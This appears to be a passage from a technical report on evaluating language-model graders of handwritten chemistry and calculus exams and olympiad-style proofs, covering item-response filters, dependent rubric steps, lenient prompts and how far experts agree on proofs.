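Cvengros and Kortemeyer (2025), in *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence*, applied the method to 296 students' scripts from a 46-part final exam. o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, marked the scripts. R² was higher for the total score (0.91) than for the six individual problems (0.61 to 0.85) because errors in opposite directions partly cancel in a total.

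With an acceptance threshold of 0.5, the filter kept 85% of the marks. The fit between automated and human totals clearly improved. The share of marks that exactly matched the assistants' did not:

| Type of question | Exact matches, all marks | Share accepted | Exact matches, accepted marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 80% | 93% | 81% |
| Short answer | 74% | 83% | 73% |
| Reaction equation | 66% | 84% | 70% |
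| Numerical | 65% | 89% | 64% |
| Drawing | 56% | 78% | 58% |
| Graphing | 33% | 94% | 30% |
| All parts | 64% | 85% | 64% |

Of all the question types, o4-mini marked graphing worst. Its agreement with the assistants on graphs was lower than Cvengros and Kortemeyer expected from random guessing, perhaps because of the grid printed behind the graph. Yet the filter accepted a larger share of marks for graphing than for any other type. The software had given at least half credit to only 25 of the 296 graphs, so low marks on this item were consistent with a model fitted to the software's own marks.

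The marks that the 2PL filter referred to a person matched the assistants' marks about as often as those it accepted, so by this measure the filter did no better than referring marks at random. An exact match is a strict standard when marks come in quarter points, however, and the filter may have removed some of the larger errors. A simpler rule left every drawing and graph to a person and used no statistics. Adding the 2PL filter to this rule referred another 8% of the marks and improved the fit only slightly.

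The chemistry results also show how misleading R² can be. When Cvengros and Kortemeyer accepted only full-credit marks, R² was 0.98, although 20% of those marks were higher than the assistants'.

### Nearly flat item curves

An item helps the filter predict only if strong candidates do clearly better on it than weak ones. Most of the calculus items didn't separate them. Nearly everyone earned the first three points for the differential equation, and almost nobody earned the last point for that problem or for the polar integral. Most of the other items had nearly flat curves. On one item, the model predicted only a 30% chance of success for a candidate with an ability of 5, and even an ability of 3 is rare on the usual scale. The curves fitted to the assistants' marks had similar shapes, so GPT-5 wasn't the cause.

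Suppose 40% of candidates succeed on an item with a discrimination of 0.2. The expected mark is then 0.35 for a candidate with an ability of −1 and 0.45 for one with an ability of 1. With an acceptance threshold of 0.3, the filter refers every credit and every refusal to a human, whatever the candidate's ability. On an item that 97% of candidates get right, it accepts all the credits and refers all the refusals. An examiner could make the same decisions from the success rates, without estimating anyone's ability. Coverage of 81% on such an exam partly reflects how many items nearly everyone got right or nearly everyone got wrong.

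The three points for the flux problem had the opposite fault. Their discriminations were so high that candidates above a certain ability were almost sure to earn them and the rest almost sure not to. Because the fitting procedure weights marks by discrimination, a few items like this can dominate the ability scale. If these three had a discrimination of 5 and another fifteen had 0.3, the three would account for 15 of the 19.5 units of weight, and the ability estimate would mostly reflect whether a candidate had solved the flux problem.

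Kortemeyer and colleagues suspect that students put less effort into the handwritten problems because the multiple-choice questions were worth more. Some may have tried the harder parts only when they were confident, which would produce all-or-nothing results.

### Too few items and candidates

Even with good items, 18 marks provide little evidence for predicting a 19th. If every item has a discrimination of 1.2 and the candidate has an even chance on each, the standard error of the ability estimate is 0.39, compared with 0.22 for 60 items. Changing one mark from credit to no credit lowers the estimate by about 0.19 with 18 items and 0.06 with 60, so each mark on a short exam has more influence on its own expected value.

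With flatter curves, the estimate becomes almost useless. At a discrimination of 0.4, the standard error for 18 items is 1.18, which is larger than the spread of ability among the candidates.

The item parameters are unstable too. If 97% of 342 candidates earn a point, only about ten fail to, and the shape of the curve depends on who those ten are. The exam had far fewer than the 40 items and 1,000 candidates in the guidance Harris reported.

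### Problems that candidates skipped

As on the thermodynamics exam, students could do well without attempting everything, and many left some or all of the handwritten problems blank. These blanks can distort the model's results because people tend to skip the problems they can't do, rather than skipping at random.

Take a candidate who attempts 9 of 18 equally difficult one-point items and earns 7 points. All the items have a discrimination of 1.2 and a difficulty of 0. An analyst can count the blanks as failures or leave them out:

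| Treatment of blanks | Estimated ability | Expected mark | Discrepancy of a credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as zero | −0.38 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Leave out | 1.04 | 0.78 | 0.22 |

With an acceptance threshold of 0.3, the filter refers all seven credits if blanks count as zero and accepts them all if it ignores blanks. Neither ability estimate is right for predicting performance on the skipped problems. Counting blanks as zero treats a decision about time as a lack of skill, while ignoring them judges the candidate only on favorite topics. A more elaborate model can treat the decision to attempt a problem as a separate response with its own link to ability. This model needs more data, and its results depend on an assumption about how candidates would have done on the problems they skipped, which can't be tested with the exam data.

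The analyst also has to know which answers are really blank. Some students wrote on the wrong pages of the booklet or attached loose sheets. GPT-5 saw only the pages assigned to each problem, so misplaced work looked the same as a blank answer. The filter is likely to refer the resulting refusals only for strong candidates.

### One sign error and four suspicious marks

One strong candidate in the calculus study made a sign error in the first step of a problem, then worked correctly from the wrong value. The teaching assistant gave follow-through credit for the later work and awarded 2 points in total. GPT-5, which was generally unable to give such credit, awarded 1 point. The filter referred four of GPT-5's marks in a row.

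The referral was useful because the software had been too strict. But such a page is much less unusual than the 2PL implies. If a candidate has a 90% chance of earning each of four points, and the outcomes are independent, losing all four happens once in 10,000 times. If one early slip means losing all four, it happens once in ten. Local independence fails here because candidates of equal ability have different chances at the later steps, depending on whether they got the first one right.

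Like repeated runs entered as separate items, the failure also makes scores look more precise than they are. Suppose a problem has four one-point items, and a candidate has a 50% chance of earning each point. Each mark then has a variance of 0.25. If the marks are independent, their sum has a variance of 4 × 0.25 = 1 and a standard error of 1 point. If they're fully dependent, the candidate gets either 0 or 4 points, both 2 points from the average, so the standard error is 2 points. An analyst who treats fully dependent marks as independent therefore understates the standard error by a factor of two.

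The same factor applies to the standard error of an ability estimate. Partial dependence lies in between. For n marks with a correlation of ρ among candidates of equal ability,

variance of the sum = n × p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

When a problem has four marks with a correlation of 0.3 between them, the true standard error is 1.38 times the one calculated by assuming independence. On a 60-point exam with 15 such problems, a candidate with an even chance of earning each mark would have a standard error of 3.9 points under independence, 5.3 with a correlation of 0.3, and 7.7 with full dependence. An examiner who relied on the 3.9-point figure would be too confident about results near the pass mark.

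Follow-through credit weakens the dependence because the marker judges each step on its own. Suppose 20% of candidates who could earn full marks make a slip in the first of four steps. With follow-through credit, each loses 1 point. Without it, each loses 4, which lowers the average by another 0.6 points and makes the later steps look harder than they are. In the chemistry exam, the assistants were told to recheck later calculations using the student's own wrong value, and they usually gave full credit if the method was right. Rechecking takes longer than comparing an answer with a key.

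Steps in a mathematics problem often depend on earlier ones. Schaus and Ronval (2026), in *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models*, studied 1,752 handwritten scripts from a Belgian entrance exam for engineering students. On a question about shipping costs, 92.7% of candidates earned the point for setting up the basic relations and 3.4% earned the point for the final result. Some of that decline is due to increasing difficulty, but candidates who go wrong early also have fewer chances to earn later points. On questions with separate parts, success depended on each part's difficulty rather than its position.

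Dependence between problems seems to matter less, at least for the marker's random errors. In five runs on the chemistry exam, the marks for a single part varied by about 0.25 points. If that variation were independent across the 46 parts, totals would have varied by about 1.7 points; they actually varied by 1.9.

### Treating a problem as one item

An analyst can avoid dependence within a problem by adding up its rubric points and modeling only the total. The partial credit model does this with a difficulty for each additional point:

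P(k points) is proportional to exp((θ − b₁) + (θ − b₂) + … + (θ − b_k))

For zero points, the exponent is 0. Suppose a four-point problem has step difficulties of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. A candidate with an ability of 1.5 has an expected score of 3.2 and a 2% chance of scoring 1 or less. A total of 1 from the software then counts as a single surprise, unusual enough to review but far more likely than one in 10,000.

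The drawback is that the model can't identify which of the four marks is doubtful, so a person has to reread the whole problem. The calculus exam would also shrink from 18 or 19 items to five. Estimating the difficulty of each step requires enough candidates at every score, but few candidates get middle scores on all-or-nothing problems.

A testlet model keeps the separate marks. A testlet is a group of items that share a text, a diagram or a problem. The model adds a term, γ, for how well this candidate did on this particular problem compared with their general ability:

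p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b + γ)))

The more γ varies between candidates, the more the items in the problem depend on each other. For an item with a discrimination of 1.2 and a difficulty of 0.5, a candidate with an ability of 1.5 normally has a 77% chance of credit. If a sign error gives the candidate a γ of −2 on that problem, the chance falls to 23%. Because the model treats the lost credit across the problem's items as one shared effect instead of several unrelated failures, its standard errors are more realistic.

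This improvement can make the filter worse at finding marking errors. If the marker wrongly denies follow-through credit, an analyst who fits the testlet model to its marks will get a low γ for the problem. The discrepancy of each later refusal then drops from 0.77 to 0.23, which is below an acceptance threshold of 0.4, so the refusals stand. Under the 2PL, the calculus candidate's page was referred partly because the model's assumption of independence was wrong. An examiner could use a testlet model to calculate the precision of scores near a pass mark, but it would be risky to use one fitted to automated marks to decide which marks a person should check.

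A single γ also applies equally to every step in a problem, but a sign error affects only later steps. Marking those steps from the student's own intermediate value addresses the cause more directly than any change to the model.

### Valid but unusual solutions

A candidate can solve the flux problem without Green's theorem by integrating along each edge of the rectangles. If the rubric has a point for applying the theorem, the marker may withhold that point but still give credit for the final answer. Suppose the theorem item has a difficulty of −1.5 and the final-answer item has a difficulty of 1.5, both with a discrimination of 1.2. A candidate of average ability then has an expected mark of 0.86 on the theorem item and 0.14 on the final answer. Each mark given has a discrepancy of 0.86 from its expected value, although the solution is correct. Kortemeyer notes that a valid solution need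 not fit the pattern of the class.

Sending this page to a person is the right outcome. The greater danger is that the marker rejects the whole solution because it doesn't recognize the method. If the candidate has an ability of −1.5, rejecting the final answer produces a discrepancy of only 0.03, so nobody reads the page.

Unfamiliar notation can cause the same mistake. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs*, Levine, Aenlle and colleagues (2026) found that models sometimes rejected rounded decimals when the reference solution had exact fractions. On one question, the rubric accepted a vector or its negative because the problem didn't specify a sign convention. GPT-5.1 sometimes failed to recognize the negative version and agreed with the human marks on 87% of rubric items, compared with 95% for GPT-5-mini and 96% for Gemini 3 Flash. For most questions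 and models, though, misreading the handwriting caused more errors than misapplying the rubric.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*, marked calculus quizzes with two rubrics. A fixed rubric listed the steps of the standard solution, and a flexible one allowed credit for other valid reasoning. The higher of the two scores was closer to the teaching assistants' marks than the score from either rubric alone. But this rule can never lower a score, so it works best when the separate rubrics are too strict.

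Human markers usually deal with new methods when they come across them. For each part of the chemistry exam, the instructor and an assistant marked about 20 solutions together and kept a log of alternative approaches. The assistant added to the log while marking the rest. An automated marker could use such a log, but someone would have to re-mark the earlier scripts whenever an entry changed the rubric.

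### One ability for several skills

Students taking the calculus exam had to calculate, sketch a region and justify statements about when a matrix is invertible. The 2PL uses one ability scale for all three tasks. Suppose a candidate's ability is 1 for calculation and −1 for sketching, and the model estimates an overall ability of 0. On items with a discrimination of 1.2 and a difficulty of 0, the candidate's true chances of success are 77% for calculations and 23% for sketches, but the model's expected mark is 0.5 for both. The filter then treats this candidate's normal successes in calculation as no more likely than failures.

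A model with a separate ability for each skill could correct this if the exam had enough items per skill. Even with five good items per skill, the standard error of each ability estimate would be at least 0.75, and the calculus exam had only one sketching item.

It's also hard to tell uneven skills from uneven marking. The sketch was among the items with the most unexpected marks in the calculus study, but software often has trouble with drawings. In a small test on a computer graphics exam, AlGhamdi (2026), in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, found that drawing items were the weakest on three of four measures of reliability. Written justifications can also be hard to mark consistently. When Schaus and Ronval marked a geometry exam four times, two criteria for a written proof got the same mark in all four runs on only 88% and 92% of scripts, compared with usually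 more than 96% for equations, coordinates and numerical answers. An analyst who fits separate abilities to automated marks may therefore measure how well the software reads diagrams.

### Changing the exam

Kortemeyer and colleagues recommend splitting long solutions into two or three sub-steps, each with its own clear criterion. This gives the model more marks, but they add much information only if the criteria are independent. Splitting a chain of four dependent points into eight would mostly repeat the same evidence.

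Visible sub-steps also make a problem less open. Splitting the flux problem into finding the divergence and then the areas of the rectangles shows students which theorem to use, when choosing the method may be the skill the examiner most wanted to test.

Another suggestion is to pool responses to anchor items, which appear in several years' exams. Three classes of 342 would provide about 1,000 candidates for estimating an anchor's difficulty and discrimination. If these parameters came from earlier human marks, the filter would also depend less on the marks it checks. But anchors have to stay secret to remain equally difficult, and they take up time that could go to new problems. If the parameters came from automated marks, a new model version could change them even when students hadn't changed.

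Giving the handwritten problems more points and their own reserved time might reduce skipping and make effort more even. But the exam relied on multiple-choice questions because the course had too few markers for open-ended ones, and the filter would still leave much of the added marking to those markers.

Improving the answer sheet takes less work. Kortemeyer and colleagues suggest printing each question above a labeled space for its answer, removing background grids, and asking students to erase mistakes instead of crossing them out. Even without these changes, a marker that reads the entire exam, as GPT-6 Astra did in 2026, can find work on the wrong page. Schaus and Ronval's system still cropped each answer from a fixed box and missed anything outside it. They suggest flagging unexpected zeros and any notes that refer to another page.

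### Lenient prompts and weak rankings

GPT-5 gave too little credit for work that followed an error, so an examiner might try asking the model to mark more generously. Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, tested this approach on 28 scripts from a discrete mathematics exam with seven open-ended questions. Their baseline prompt required explicit evidence and complete justification, while their "liberal" prompt called for partial credit for valid ideas despite imperfect notation or presentation. The table shows the average error in total scores and the correlation with human totals.

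| Model | Error, baseline | Error, liberal | Correlation, baseline | Correlation, liberal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Extended | 12.7 | 8.0 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.5 | 8.2 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro Extended | 14.7 | 11.8 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking | 16.0 | 11.3 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16.3 | 11.1 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.4 | 13.8 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

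The liberal prompt reduced the error for all six models, but the ranking of candidates stayed weak. This is consistent with the prompt mainly correcting the markers' overall severity. Adding a constant to every score would have had a similar effect.

Even the improved marks were poor. The best root-mean-square error among the models was 10.7 points. The published error measures imply that the human totals spanned about 30 points, so if they roughly followed a bell curve, their standard deviation was about 7.5 points. Giving every student the class average would then have produced a smaller error than the best model did, also about 7.5 points.

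With 28 scripts, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.34 runs from about −0.04 to 0.63, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's apparent loss of ranking accuracy may be due to chance. Sapkota and Murshed added the liberal prompt after seeing that the baseline was too harsh, and reported no test on a separate set of scripts. Some of the errors may have come from file handling, since Gemini 3.5 Flash couldn't reliably process the whole set at once and the researchers had to split it into three.

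Schaus and Ronval got much better rankings on their larger entrance exam in the same year. Gemini 3.8 Flash's marks correlated with human scores at 0.92 to 0.97 in geometry, trigonometry, algebra and analysis, with average errors of 5% to 7% of the scale. Their system used separate yes-or-no criteria with wording tested on four or five scripts per question, and ordinary code added up the points. The study isn't a direct replication, because it used a different exam, model and method and didn't compare lenient and strict prompts. It does show that language models can rank candidates on open-ended mathematics.

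Their results also suggest that asking for leniency would sometimes be a mistake. With the same rubric, a smaller model, GLM 5.3 Flash, overmarked analysis scripts by an average of 4.9 points out of 50, often because it credited steps that merely resembled the right formula.

Despite the high correlations, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the human markers disagreed about whether the candidate had reached half the points on 15% of trigonometry scripts, or about 65 out of 442. Schaus and Ronval checked the scripts with the largest score differences and found that the software was sometimes right. In some cases, a human marker had clicked "100% correct answer" for a blank response instead of the option next to it. Students who lost points through such slips usually got them corrected when they reviewed their scripts, but no students had reported errors in their favor.

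## Grading proofs when experts disagree

A disputed mark on a proof can be much harder to settle than the wrong clicks on the Belgian entrance exam, which anyone could confirm by looking at the script. One marker may have missed an error that another noticed, or they may agree about the error but not about how many points the rest of the proof is worth. Most of the methods described so far compare automated marks with human ones, so any doubt about the human marks carries over to the results.

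### What changes with a full proof

A proof question usually states its conclusion or makes it easy to guess, so nearly all the credit is for the argument, and a single gap can make the rest worthless. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) describes how o3, an OpenAI model, tried to find every strictly increasing function g that takes all real values and satisfies g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x. It tested functions of the form ax + b, found g(x) = 5x and declared this the only solution. The answer is right, but o3 skipped the hard part, which is ruling out functions of any other form. Its solution would earn few or no points in a competition.

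A solution earns partial credit for steps that lead toward a full proof. Mathematical olympiads mark each problem from 0 to 7, and *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru et al., 2025) reproduces a marking scheme for a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). The task is to prove that a certain polynomial has a non-real root. The scheme gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case and 2 points for each of the three steps that follow. A solution that stops after the first of those steps can get at most 3 points, and one with a flaw in the last step can get at most 5.

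A candidate who takes a different route from the marking scheme may not complete any of its listed steps, so the marker has to judge how close that route comes to a proof. Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) point out in *RefGrader* that this is hard for markers who can't finish the candidate's approach, even if they can solve the problem another way.

There may also be only six problems, which is too few for the item-response discrepancy to be useful. With a discrimination of 1.2, an ability estimate from five items has a standard error of at least 0.75. An error of that size would move the expected mark on the sixth problem from 0.5 to either 0.29 or 0.71. Splitting each proof into more items would add little information, because the steps of one proof are not locally independent.

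*IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), which tests AI models on research-level problems, also applies item response theory to proofs, but to estimate missing scores. Mathematicians haven't graded every model on every problem, so a partial credit model fills the gaps with expected scores. Even with 62 problems, the choice of problems leaves a standard error of about 7 percentage points on the leading models' results. GPT-5.4's estimated complete-solution rate of 49% is therefore not clearly better than Gemini 3.1 Pro's 46%.

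### How far experts agree

To check their grading, Schmitt and colleagues had several mathematicians independently score answers to 18 of the questions from 0 (no progress) to 3 (complete solution). In 144 paired judgments, the two graders gave the same score 56.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.40. They were within one point of each other 89.6% of the time, but two graders choosing scores at random would be that close 62.5% of the time.

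Graders agreed more often about whether the final result was correct (93.7%) than about whether the logic was faulty (66.7%). The second grader sometimes marked a solution wrong without knowing that a published result it cited existed and applied. Schmitt and colleagues expect fewer such mistakes in the benchmark itself, where each question's author grades the answers.

Judges agree more often when the problems are easier and the scale is simpler. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges with olympiad experience marked 5,062 AI-written proofs as correct or incorrect. Most of the problems came from high-school competitions. About a tenth of the proofs went to two judges, who agreed on 90.4% of them. Since 43% of the whole collection was correct, this corresponds to a kappa of about 0.80. Most disagreements arose because one judge overlooked an error, which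 clearer instructions couldn't have prevented.

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues planted errors in correct solutions to the USAMO 2025 problems and had two experts mark the 48 resulting solutions. In *When LLMs Help* (2026), Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro compared how graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants graded 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question in a computer science course.

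| Study | Scale | Same mark | Within one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmitt and colleagues, research-level | 0–3 | 56% | 90% |
| Ospanov and colleagues, olympiad with planted errors | 0–7 | 58% | 85% |
| Ma and colleagues, competitions | 0–7 | not reported | 87.5% |
| Dekoninck and colleagues, competitions | correct or incorrect | 90% | – |
| Mahinpei and colleagues, university course | rubric categories | 87% | – |

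Judging proofs only as correct or incorrect doesn't guarantee high agreement. In *GTBench* (2026), a benchmark of graph theory problems, kappa between two experts was only 0.52 to 0.57.

### What a calibrated probability predicts

When an automated marker gives a proof a 90% chance of being correct, the number could be a prediction about the proof itself, the mark one expert would give, or a panel's final ruling. These probabilities can differ a lot. If six out of ten qualified experts would accept a proof, the probability that a randomly chosen one of them accepts it is 0.6. A panel that decides by majority would probably accept it, but the proof may still contain a fatal error that only the other four noticed.

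Calibration data can only support predictions about the kind of mark it contains. If each proof in the sample has one human mark, the examiner learns how often the software agrees with one human. To predict whether a proof is valid, the examiner also needs to know how often the human markers are wrong, which agreement alone doesn't determine.

Dekoninck and colleagues estimate the error rate by assuming that every judge errs independently with the same probability p. Two judges then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

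(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904

This gives p = 5%. But subtle errors are hard for everyone to spot, so judges are likely to miss the same ones. Suppose instead that all judges mark the same 80.8% of the proofs correctly, and that on the other 19.2% each judge is as likely to be wrong as right. Two judges would still agree on 90.4% of the proofs, but each would be wrong on 9.6%, and both would be wrong on 4.8%.

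The two assumptions lead to different conclusions about GPT-5's accuracy. On 292 of these proofs, the majority verdict of five GPT-5 runs matched the human mark 90.8% of the time. If errors are independent, a perfect marker would match 95% of the time, and GPT-5's error rate would be about 5%. Under the second assumption, even a perfect marker would match only 90.4% of the time, so GPT-5 could be nearly perfect, or it could be making the same mistakes as the judges.

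Contested proofs also weaken the case for referral, which assumes that a person will grade better than the software. In the second scenario, another judge with the same training would be guessing on the proofs that most need review. The examiner would do better to find someone who knows the field or allow much more time for each proof.

When experts disagree about partial credit, there may be no correct mark. The software could then predict the probability of each mark, such as a 40% chance that an expert gives 5 points, 40% for 6 and 20% for 2. Checking whether these probabilities are calibrated requires several experts to mark at least a sample of the proofs independently and record their marks before they confer. Discussion produces a better single mark, but if the data set keeps only that mark, it no longer shows which proofs were disputed.

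### Accurate averages and unreliable marks

The best-known result in favor of automated proof grading comes from Luong and colleagues, who built ProofAutoGrader on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and gave it a reference solution and grading guidelines for each problem. They used it to grade proofs by 14 AI systems, which human experts had already graded. ProofAutoGrader's average scores for the systems correlated with the experts' at 0.96 on 30 basic problems and 0.93 on 30 advanced ones. Across a larger group of 170 internal systems, the correlation on the advanced problems was 0.87.

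Each of these averages covers 30 proofs, so errors on individual proofs largely cancel. On the basic problems, the 14 human averages had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points out of 7. Suppose the software's errors were independent, with a typical size of 2.7 points per proof. Averaging 30 of them would reduce the typical error to 2.7 / √30, or 0.5 points, and the correlation would be

1.7 / √(1.7² + 0.5²) = 0.96

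The published correlation is compatible with errors this large and with constant leniency, though the calculation doesn't show that ProofAutoGrader's errors were this large. An error of 2.7 points matters little when ranking AI systems, but it could cause a nearly complete proof to be graded as a failure.

Luong and colleagues also tested models on individual proofs. Each model sorted 1,000 proofs into four categories of roughly equal size: correct, almost correct, partial and incorrect. The most accurate model, o3, chose the experts' category 54.0% of the time, while guessing would give about 25%. Averaging doesn't entirely explain the contrast with 0.96, because these models saw no reference solutions or guidelines. Luong and colleagues recommend using ProofAutoGrader alongside human checking when individual grades have to be accurate.

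Correlation can be misleading even when it is calculated from individual proofs. When Mahdavi and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade olympiad solutions from 0 to 7 in a single step, its marks correlated with human marks at 0.66. But its average error was 2.3 points, compared with 1.9 if every solution had been given the average human mark. The model could separate complete proofs from incomplete ones, which is enough for a fairly high correlation when most solutions are near one end of the scale. However, it almost never gave fewer than 3 points, even to solutions that deserved 0.

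### Reference solutions and marking schemes

Ma and colleagues measured how much extra information helps a model grade proofs. Their data set has 435 AI-written proofs for 145 competition problems. Five experts marked the proofs from 0 to 7. The table shows results with o3 as the grader.

| Information given to o3 | Average error (points) | Within one point of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and proof only | 1.68 | 50% |
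| Plus reference solution | 1.33 | 65% |
| Plus marking scheme | 1.07 | 73% |
| Plus both | 0.96 | 77% |
| Plus both, median of five runs | 0.93 | 78% |

The last row is the system named ProofGrader. The marking scheme helped most, and repeated runs added little. Without either document, o3 overscored weak proofs, those worth 0 to 2 points, by an average of 1.7 points, and could not measure how much progress a failed attempt had made.

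Mahdavi and colleagues' RefGrader writes its own marking scheme. It groups known solutions by approach, finds the group closest to the candidate's proof, breaks that approach into steps, divides 7 points among them, and looks for errors in the candidate's proof. The best variant reduced the average grading error on the olympiad solutions from 2.3 points to 1.3 and raised quadratic weighted kappa from 0.36 to 0.73. For most variants, averaging repeated runs gave no consistent improvement, as one would expect if most grading errors recur from run to run.

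By contrast, a reference solution made little difference when Dekoninck and colleagues asked only whether a proof was correct. GPT-5's accuracy was 89.3% without the reference and 89.0% with it. This fits Mahdavi and colleagues' explanation that partial credit is the harder task. A grader can reject a proof after finding one fatal error, but to give partial credit it has to judge the rest of the proof against what a complete solution would need.

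ProofGrader's results are weakened by the fact that the software and the experts used the same marking schemes. Gemini 2.5 Pro had written these schemes, and experts judged about 85% of them to be reasonable and of high quality. The experts treated the schemes as guidance, not strict rules, but accuracy still fell when Ma and colleagues replaced them with newly generated ones, so some of the measured agreement comes from using the same schemes.

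### Fluent errors and unfamiliar routes

Proof graders often accept arguments that look rigorous but aren't. Luong and colleagues describe a solution that shows A ≥ B and A ≥ C, then concludes that B ≥ C. ProofAutoGrader missed this basic error in a long chain of inequalities. Ma and colleagues found that ProofGrader sometimes rewarded solutions for following the structure of the rubric even though the solutions' central claim was false.

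*QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such errors are in university mathematics. Five AI models wrote proofs for 272 problems. The proofs were then graded by 48 experts with PhD-level training and by seven AI models, some of which had also written proofs. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1, and the experts passed 67.7% of them. In the table, the last figures for GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick are calculated from the others.

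| Judge | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Sound proofs failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was closest to the experts', but only because the sound proofs it failed partly offset the flawed ones it passed. Out of 1,000 proofs, it would pass about 594 sound ones and 128 flawed ones, so more than one in six of its passes would be wrong.

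The bias also varied by subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's scores were 0.36 too high on average. In complex analysis, Grok 4's were 0.15 too low, apparently because it penalized proofs for leaving out routine steps, which experts accept. A single severity correction for each judge would not fix this. A stricter rubric didn't fix it either. When Gonzalez and colleagues told GPT-5.2 Pro to penalize advanced theorems used without proof, its correlation with the experts barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.67. The experts hadn't used that rubric, so the result doesn't show which rubric is better, but it suggests that the model largely failed to follow the instruction.

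Automated graders can also be too harsh on solutions that differ from the reference. In one geometry problem, a solution took a completely new approach but omitted a condition from its main lemma. The lemma follows immediately once the condition is restored. A human grader gave the solution 6 out of 7 points, but ProofAutoGrader marked the whole solution wrong.

The main problem in Mahinpei and colleagues' course was that the automated marker was too harsh. Two copies of o3-mini, a small OpenAI model, marked each answer, and a third chose between their marks. For solution quality, the marker agreed with graduate assistants on 67% of answers and with undergraduate assistants on 63%. On the last part of the question, which built on the earlier parts, the two groups of assistants agreed with each other 93% of the time, but the marker agreed with either group only 33% of the time. It often found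 real mistakes but treated them as more serious than the assistants did. It also penalized students for omitting steps that the course allowed them to skip and for using a different strategy from the instructor's.

This was a small test of an old model, but it raises the question of whether results from the larger benchmarks, which mostly contain proofs written by AI, apply to student proofs. Schmitt and colleagues found that AI models often make just one mistake and present it confidently, for example as a well-known result. Students are more likely to write short, untidy proofs with gaps. A grader that is lenient towards polished AI proofs could therefore be harsh towards students, so an examiner can't assume that a correction estimated on one kind of proof will work on the other.

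### Grading accuracy in the second half of 2026

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) tested newer models on the individual proofs that Luong and colleagues collected. Each model received a reference solution, and a score of at least 6 counted as a pass. On a sample of 200 proofs, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the human pass or fail decision 85.5% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84%. Failing every proof would have matched the human decision 71.5% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B, a model with public weights, averaged 85.1% agreement over four runs at about a hundredth of Claude's cost. Claude and Gemini ranked proofs by quality slightly better than the cheaper models did.

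Grayzel also combined three cheap models on all 1,000 proofs. The rates below follow from the published results.

| Rule for passing a proof | Deserving proofs passed | Undeserving proofs passed | Passes that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two models pass it | 91% | 16% | 26% |
| All three models pass it | 78% | 7% | 15% |

Requiring unanimity works like raising the threshold for a pass. But the last column depends on the share of proofs that deserve to pass, which was 34% here. If that share were only 10% and the error rates stayed the same, then out of 1,000 proofs the unanimous rule would pass 78 deserving ones and 61 undeserving ones, so 44% of its passes would be wrong.

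Partial credit remains harder to assign. In October 2026, Ospanov and colleagues reported that none of the 20 models they tested agreed with the experts as closely as the two experts agreed with each other (quadratic weighted kappa 0.76). Their own system has a model argue for each of the eight possible marks and then rate how fair each argument is, making more attempts at the promising ones. Compared with ProofGrader, it raised kappa by 26% and reduced grading error by 14%. The main test set has only 48 solutions to six problems, and its errors were planted, so they may differ from the ones candidates make.

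Software does much better when it grades only one step of a proof. *Mask-Proof* (2026) hides a step of a known proof, asks for it, and has a model judge whether the answer is mathematically equivalent to the original. The majority verdict of GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts' consensus 96.8% of the time. But a candidate who fills in one step doesn't have to find the proof, so an exam made of such questions would test a different skill.

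On this evidence, pass or fail decisions on olympiad proofs are about 85% accurate when the grader has a reference solution, and partial credit is less reliable than a second expert's mark. The newest models may do better. Grayzel ran the tests in about May 2026 and did not include GPT-6 Astra, which later marked the ETH thermodynamics exam far better than its predecessors.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

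Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check every step. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the stated definitions and axioms. An examiner then doesn't need a confidence score or an acceptance threshold to decide whether the proof is valid, however fluent or unusual the argument is.

Someone still has to check that the formal theorem matches the original problem. The first problem of USAMO 2025 is to prove that, for any positive integers k and d, there is a number N such that, for every odd n above N, all the digits of nᵏ in base 2n are greater than d. A formal version could mistakenly state that for every odd n there is an N such that, if n is above N, the digits are greater than d. Lean would accept a very short proof of this version, because setting N equal to n means the condition is never met.

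In *FormalTCS* (2026), a benchmark based on research in theoretical computer science, independent experts agreed 86% of the time on a paper's core claim, 90% on how to state it in ordinary language and 93% on the formal proof. Agreement is easier to reach on an exam, because each question has one statement and several people can check it before anyone sits the exam.

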